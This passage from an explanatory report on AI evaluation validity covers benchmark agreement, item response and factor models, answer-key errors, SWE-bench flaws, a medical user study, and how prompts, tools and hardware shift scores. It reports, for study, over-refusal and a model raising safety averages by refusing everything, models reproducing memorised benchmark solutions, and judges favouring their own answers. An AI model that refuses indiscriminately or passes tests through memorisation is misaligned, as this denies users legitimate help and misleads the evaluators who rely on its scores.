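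For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team compared rankings with Spearman's correlation. If dₘ is the difference between model m's ranks on two benchmarks and n is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₘ² / (n(n² − 1)).

For the 37 benchmarks whose items have right and wrong answers, it also fitted the one-parameter model to each pair twice, first giving each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. The team hid 20% of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A near-zero gain in AUC from using separate abilities means that one ability describes the pair about as well as two.

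| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Among benchmarks with the same label, safety benchmarks agreed much less on how models rank than capability benchmarks did. Their average rank correlation was 0.29 lower, and many correlations for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection were close to zero or negative. Swapping one bias benchmark for another could give a quite different ranking of the same models.

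Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since two benchmarks of different capabilities agreed as closely, on average, as two of the same capability, excluding summarisation. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark therefore adds little information to its rank on a knowledge benchmark. This may be partly because Desai and colleagues allowed only five tokens for a multiple-choice answer, so most models couldn't write out their reasoning on problems from the law school admission test. GSM8K was an exception, since its prompt asked for a step-by-step solution.

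Scoring format also predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the team estimated how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the correlation. With three formats (multiple choice, written answers scored by exact match, and written answers graded by a model judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two formats, judge-graded and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

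That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grading format was hard to separate from the concept. Among these three concepts, only refusal had any judge-graded benchmarks, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models alike, and this counted as agreement within a format. The exception is more informative, since SG-Bench's multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks. Similarly, scores for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark agreed far more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

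Refusal and over-refusal were clearly distinct. Models that were better at declining harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, with an average rank correlation of −0.42. But the large gain from modeling separate abilities doesn't prove that models have two independent traits. In the one-parameter formula, more ability always raises the chance of success, so a single tendency to refuse, which helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, would also look like two abilities.

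Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many safety benchmarks ranked models much as a general capability score did. In the newer data, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04. The difference was clearer for some individual benchmarks. For example, the accuracy score of the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning than with bias. Privacy and unsafe behaviour scores correlated negatively with capability, so more capable models tended to score worse.

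### One general ability or several

If benchmarks of different capabilities rank models alike, one general ability might lie behind them all. Researchers look for such abilities with a latent factor model,

x = Lf + e.

This is the reflective measurement model with several abilities instead of one. Here x is the list of one language model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities (the factors), L contains the strengths of the factors' effects on the scores (the loadings), and e is error. The software estimates L from the correlations between benchmarks. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac fitted a model of this kind to 591 language models and found one factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", that affected every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores.

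In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) suspected that this factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The ordinary factor model again produced a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

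Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" with two changes. It lets the logarithm of a model's parameter count influence its abilities, and it links abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since scores can't go below the guessing rate or above 100%. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion produced by model size. But a version with the curve and without model size gave almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve was enough to break up the dominant factor.

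A simpler calculation in the thesis gives a better idea of how much size matters. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that parameter count predicted. Size therefore explains some of the agreement, but much remains. Some of the rest could come from other shared causes, such as how long a model trained, which parameter count doesn't capture. A textbook on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that estimated ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

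The thesis also tested whether the new ability estimates could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The estimates did better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The thesis's main contribution is a model that separates size, ability and benchmark-specific error, so that researchers can test whether an apparent ability reflects more than size.

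*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), extends item response theory to several abilities at once. It covers 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Without information about each benchmark's purpose, the software identified two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks matched their intended purpose. MMLU-Pro, a test of reasoning and knowledge, correlated at 0.97 with general reasoning, and HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, correlated at 0.90 in absolute value with safety.

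WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, was not a reliable measure of safety. It gives better scores to models with less of this knowledge, so a model could score well just by knowing little. Models that reason better tend to know more, so WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning.

BenchMIRT also found differences inside single benchmarks. HarmBench's requests for phishing emails were associated with safety, while its requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less so. WildJailbreak mixes 2,000 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones, and the harmless ones were associated more with general reasoning. An average over all the prompts hides this difference. BenchMIRT's predictions of whether a model would get a particular unseen question right were correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's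 average on the benchmark. The plain average was slightly better for ranking models.

The number of dimensions researchers find depends on which benchmarks they include. Ai2 found two using six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found three using eight safety benchmarks. The researchers collected answers from 192 models and used the 134 with complete enough data for this analysis. A single dimension explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether there are two dimensions or three.

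HarmBench and another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal. All three belonged to the same factor, with over-refusal at the opposite end, which is evidence for a single tendency to refuse. Averaging safety scores can therefore be misleading, because if most of the benchmarks reward refusal, a model can raise its average by refusing more of everything.

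The three factors also coincide with three ways of scoring. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. The two in the contextual harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, were the only ones scored by searching answers for set phrases. The two in the truthfulness factor used other kinds of trained scorer. The contextual harm factor could therefore partly reflect the scoring method. Campbell and Fiske's table would separate trait from method, but it would require scoring the same answers in more than one way.

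### Why benchmarks agree or disagree

Weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is bad, because the construct may be formative, meaning that it is made up of distinct parts. Desai and colleagues suggest that safety concepts may be like the Apgar score, which adds up five separate signs of a newborn's condition. Two bias benchmarks could then each measure a different part of bias well, but it would still be a mistake to treat them as interchangeable because they share a label.

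Noise can also hide real agreement. In classical test theory, the correlation that researchers observe is

r_observed = r_true × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If two traits correlate at 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.4. Small samples of items make this worse, and Desai and colleagues had just 30 items for MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems.

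Strong agreement is also ambiguous because it can come from a shared cause. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Reasoning and knowledge may correlate across language models in the same way, because developers who spend more on training improve both. The correlation wouldn't show that the two are one ability, or that training aimed at one would improve the other. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability in their comparisons, and they suggest doing so in future work.

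Psychologists traditionally check a new test against an already validated one. Few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated, so Desai and colleagues compared each benchmark with all the others that carried the same label. This protects against one bad comparison, but if most privacy benchmarks were poor, a good one would disagree with the rest.

Fitting item response models to AI data is also hard, because benchmarks have thousands of items but researchers test relatively few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Older estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same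 problem in real data. They split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding statistical constraints raised this to 68%. They also rejected the one-parameter model's assumption that all items discriminate equally on all eight of their benchmarks, which is a reason to put less weight on small differences in Desai and colleagues' item-level results.

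Finally, the correlations depend on which models researchers include. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Most findings held in both groups, but some numbers changed. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 to 0.38, while the correlation between refusal and over-refusal weakened from −0.51 to −0.30. If developers get better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, that correlation could weaken further without any change to the benchmarks.

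## Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right, counting all the cases that a test stands for and not only the ones in it. Let D be that population, in which each case has an input x and a correct answer y. The accuracy of a model f is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn case right:

A(f) = P(f(x) = y), for (x, y) drawn from D.

Evaluators can't test every case, so they draw a sample and report the share the model gets right. This benchmark score is an estimate of A(f). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that nearly all empirical work in machine learning assumes the estimate will hold for future cases from D.

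It is often unclear what D is. ImageNet's creators collected photographs from Flickr and similar sites in the late 2000s and kept those that a clear majority of paid workers matched to the label. A score on ImageNet could therefore represent accuracy on all photographs, on online photographs of that period, or on easily recognised ones, and a model may do better on one of these than another. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually have no precise definition of the population they sample. This matters in practice because, as *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* points out, new methods often do worse than expected on datasets that resemble those used in the papers that introduced them.

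### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a disease. A model that calls every scan healthy scores 95%, although it misses all 50 diseased scans. A model that finds 45 of the 50 but wrongly flags 80 healthy scans is right on 915 scans, so it scores 91.5%.

Precision and recall separate the two kinds of error. Write TP for the diseased scans that the model flags (true positives), FP for the healthy scans it flags (false positives) and FN for the diseased scans it misses (false negatives). Then

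precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 45 / 125 = 36%,

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 45 / 50 = 90%.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of patients the model finds. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 51.4%.

The program that labels every case healthy scores poorly on F1, but F1 is also biased. The last row of this table adds a model that flags only the clearest cases.

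| | Patients found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every scan healthy | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95.0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Flags freely | 45 of 50 | 80 | 91.5% | 36.0% | 90.0% | 51.4% |
| Flags cautiously | 25 of 50 | 5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

The cautious model scores higher on both accuracy and F1, even though it misses half the patients. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a doctor might accept 75 more false alarms to find 20 more patients. Choosing between the models requires judging how bad each kind of error is, which none of these metrics measures.

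Precision also depends on how common the disease is. The model that flags freely might be used at a clinic where 500 of 1,000 scans showed the disease. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms among healthy people, it would find 450 patients and raise about 42 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 36% to 91% without any change to the model.

### Wrong reference answers

All these figures assume that the answer key is right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They used software to flag labels that a trained model rated as unlikely, then showed each flagged item to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged items had errors by this standard,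 which put the error rate at 3.3% on average and 6% for ImageNet. The true rates could be higher, because the workers didn't check unflagged items. When experts spent about a minute on each image in a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found label problems in 16%, which would bring the overall rate close to 20%.

Removing the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers. But on the mislabelled images alone, the large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. Some of the reversal comes from the scoring, since a single guess can't match both the old and the new label of an image. The corrected labels were also predictions from a ResNet-50 network that workers then approved,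 which may have favoured similar models such as ResNet-18.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives an error rate for ImageNet between those two estimates. It used a complete human re-annotation of the 50,000 images that researchers normally test on, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Another relabelling gives 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the error rate depends on who decides what counts as correct.

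Guo also found that the errors pile up among the images that models find hardest. When a benchmark becomes saturated, researchers often build a harder one from the items that current models still fail. But a model also fails an item when its label is wrong. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that every model fails, and c the share of mislabelled images that every model fails, then the share of wrong labels in the new, harder set is

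θ = πc / f.

In one test, all 66 classifiers misclassified the same 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the total. Of these, 61% were mislabelled. By back-calculation, about a fifth of all the mislabelled images in the test were in this group, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

The benchmark ImageNet-Hard used this kind of selection, and none of the accepted labels is correct for 32% of the images it took from ImageNet. Careful checking after the selection may prevent this problem. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images of single objects after the selection, and Guo reports wrong labels in about 10% of a sample of those images, no more than in ImageNet itself.

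*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) reports that labels in text benchmarks rarely change after release and that later benchmarks copy them, including the mistakes. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed reuse data from earlier ones. Land used item response theory to flag suspicious items and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

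Benchmark questions can also be faulty. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, has separate categories for faulty questions, answers and worked solutions. If a question leaves out a condition needed to solve it, correcting the answer key won't help.

Even expert authors and reviewers miss many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The website Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. That would make sense if the old version had marked correct answers wrong for every model.

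### New items from the old recipe

A benchmark with a perfect key can still contain unrepresentative items. To test this, Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs, the one on which models did 11% to 14% worse. They split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations they come from. The first bracket is the advantage a model gets because researchers have adjusted it to the old test images. The second is a difference between the populations. The third is luck in drawing the new sample, which would rarely exceed one percentage point with 10,000 images.

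Researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, so adjustment to the old images was the obvious suspect. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. But the results followed a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent. A model that was one point better on the old photographs was, on average, slightly more than one point better on the new ones, and the ranking barely changed. This is good evidence that years of progress on ImageNet were not just adjustment to its test set, although it can't rule out a kind of adjustment that cost every model about the same.

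The remaining possible explanation was a difference between the populations of images. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same pool of Flickr images and removed wrong labels by hand. The sets differed in how often paid workers had matched the images to their labels.

| New test set | Average share of workers who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to match the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
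| At least 70% acceptance for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Selecting different correctly labelled photographs from the same source changed the average score by 14 points. Nearly all the neural networks in the study had scores within about 14 points of each other.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the first of these test sets was harder to recognise than the original, although it was meant to match the original's average acceptance of 71%. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the ratings were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many confusing photographs, but the new pool still contained them, so a high rating was more likely to be luck for a new photograph than for an original one. When the team collected 40 fresh ratings per image,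 acceptance averaged 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that most of the 11.7-point loss of accuracy came from accidentally selecting harder photographs rather than from a weakness in the models, with 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) left unexplained.

### SWE-bench Verified

Test items can also appear in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated score gives the share of test items the model got right, but it no longer estimates accuracy on new ones. Errors in the answer key can help reveal contamination, because a model is unlikely to agree with a wrong answer unless it has learned the key. Land examined reward models, which developers train to rate other models' answers, and found one that agreed with detected labelling errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

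SWE-bench Verified, for some time the most prominent test of AI programming, had both contaminated items and faulty grading. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a change to the code). Unit tests, small programs that check the code's behaviour, then grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should still do so if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, and a patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

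OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

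In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task involved making a program read type hints in Python code, but its tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

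The 59.4% rate applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer could score at most about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, over up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some original solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. The published examples were selected, so they show that the models had seen some tasks but not how many points this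 added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, retracts that recommendation about five months after it was made. It estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. By then, the best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since 80% and 30% add up to 110%, the best model must have passed at least about a tenth of the tasks despite their flaws. One possible reason is that some tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

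Flawed tasks can also affect comparisons between models. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to audit several benchmarks, including both of these. Across five of them, removing the flagged tasks raised scores by 10.5% on average and changed the rankings. The auditor could read the models' attempts at each task, so it may have been more likely to flag tasks that models failed. That bias alone would raise scores once the flagged tasks were removed.

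### Would the maintainers merge it?

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than programmers apply to each other's work. The maintainers of an open-source project review a proposed change before they merge it into the project's main code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

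They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. Even so, the adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these only had poor style, but others failed to solve the issue or broke other code.

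Like the scan, the unit tests are a detector, in this case of good patches. If a good patch is one that maintainers would merge, the tests' precision was about one half. Tests that require unnecessary details lower recall instead, because they reject good patches. METR looked for such cases among 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch. This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the two teams examined different things. OpenAI concentrated on difficult tasks and looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked at a few patches that models had actually written.

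The comparison with human programmers is unequal because the models had one attempt and could not revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

### A model alone and a person using it

A correct answer may also fail to help the person who receives it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to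 a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people in the control group as for those using a model. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

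The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, with a precision of 34.0%. Participants' final lists had a precision of 38.7%, hardly better than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions.

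Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

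The participants were acting out written cases and were not ill or frightened themselves. The study also took place in 2024, and current models are far stronger. They may be better at getting people to mention symptoms they left out, but higher exam scores would not show this improvement, since the 2024 models already did well on exams.

### Narrow claims

One reply to these criticisms is that a narrow score is fine if the claim based on it is equally narrow. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified can be taken to mean that the model's patches pass the hidden tests on 80% of 500 known issues, rather than that the model can do 80% of real programming work. METR accepts that benchmarks are informative and can help compare models, and objects only to treating them as decisive evidence about usefulness.

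The reply is largely right, and the medical study supports it. The figure of 94.9% is a sound measure of how often those models could name a relevant condition when a doctor had written out the case. Because the models did so well alone, Bean and colleagues could look for the problem in the conversations instead of in the models' medical knowledge. A score for people using the models would not have separated these two possible sources.

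A narrow claim can still go beyond the evidence. The claim "This model can fix 80% of bugs in these 12 Python projects" includes bugs that nobody has reported yet. If the model learned some of the fixes for the tested bugs during training, its score may overstate how well it will do on new ones.

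## How the test is run and scored

Two teams can give the same model the same questions, mark its answers with the same key and still report different scores. One team may have worded the prompt differently, allowed more time or used a bigger computer. A score therefore measures a model together with its set-up. A gap between two models' scores is good evidence about the models only if their set-ups match.

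Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers from fields including computer vision, language processing and computational biology, and found much the same complaints about evaluation in all of them. They divided the failures into those of internal validity and those of external validity. Failures of internal validity arise within a single learning problem, for example when researchers compare a new method with a poor baseline or reuse a test set until their methods fit it. Failures of external validity arise between problems, for example when progress on one doesn't carry over to another. Testing two models with different set-ups threatens internal validity because the set-ups can produce a difference in scores even on the same test items.

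### From the prompt to the recorded answer

A run starts with a prompt, which may contain instructions and worked examples as well as the question. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing, capital letters and separators, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. This was the largest change in the study, and the model is small by today's standards, so a current model's accuracy is unlikely to change as much.

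Software then has to find the answer in the model's output. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared three programs for running MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The original program chose whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable. HELM's program took the most probable of all possible next tokens and marked the model wrong if it was not the correct letter. The Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the four full answers.

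| Model | Original program | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA led by about 7 points in the first two programs and trailed by 4 in the third. The prompts also differed slightly, so extraction may not explain the whole gap.

Evaluators often restrict the form of an answer to make it easier to find. Desai and colleagues used instructions such as "Respond only with a number" for benchmarks scored by exact match. Such instructions let evaluators score more of the answers, but scores can fall when a model can't write out its working, as GSM8K showed. The restriction lowers scores less for newer models that reason privately before they answer.

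### Tools, budgets and attempts

The set-up has more influence on agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and react to the results. It determines what an agent can do and remember.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the organisation ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores compare the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. A player scores 100% by completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. This is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games.

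Tools can greatly raise a model's score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far and use it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's standard set-up. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same in both cases. ARC Prize also tried a set-up in which the model could run its own code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

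A token budget limits how much a model can write, including its private reasoning. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. It scored 35.2% with the setting at "none", so more reasoning did not always help. In another set-up, which preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the budget will have the same effect in different set-ups. More computation also helped on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives o3's score as 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

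The number of attempts changes what a score means. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chances over k attempts are

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

P(success every time) = pᵏ.

A model with a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, but only an 8% chance of solving it all five times. A programmer who can recognise a good solution and discard the rest may care about the first figure, while an airline whose customers get only one attempt each would care about consistency. Yao and colleagues measured consistency in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but just under 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight. The result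 was higher because the model could solve some tasks almost every time.

Selecting among attempts can also inflate a score. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 90 on a game. One run averages 75, but rerunning after every 60 and keeping the higher score gives an average of 82.5, even if the second setting is no better than the first. The rule can't account for most of a rise from 13% to 95%, but it makes the effect of the tools harder to isolate. (Extra attempts also cost money, which a score alone does not reveal.)

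### Hardware

The score of an agent that writes and runs programs can depend on how powerful its computer is. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of programming tasks, under six resource settings. These ranged from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended memory and processor allowances to no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement.

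Scores rose with more resources partly because fewer runs crashed. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limits to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources. But scores hardly changed over that range, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With still more resources, scores rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory.

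One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing many standard software packages. Under tight limits, this uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Terminal-Bench scores obtained under different limits therefore measure different abilities. Tight limits reward memory-efficient programming, while generous limits reward agents that make good use of plentiful resources.

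The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead under 3 points on such benchmarks unless the set-ups match and are public. Its engineers also noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly.

Some items may not run. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on the full benchmark could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

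### Grading and model judges

A grader can check what an agent wrote or what it did. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, and the grader has to check the database to see whether a reservation exists. Checking the database isn't always enough. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request, because the correct final database is then the same as the original.

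Unit tests can grade a patch and exact match can grade a number, but a summary or a letter has no single correct wording. Evaluators can pay people to grade such answers or have a model do it. The model judge typically receives the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and returns a mark. It may also compare two answers and pick the better one.

To validate a judge, evaluators have people grade some of the same answers, then compare how often the judge agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But when the team swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. Some judges also preferred longer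 answers, and there were weaker signs that they favoured their own. Asking for a verdict in both orders exposes the order bias but doesn't address the other two.

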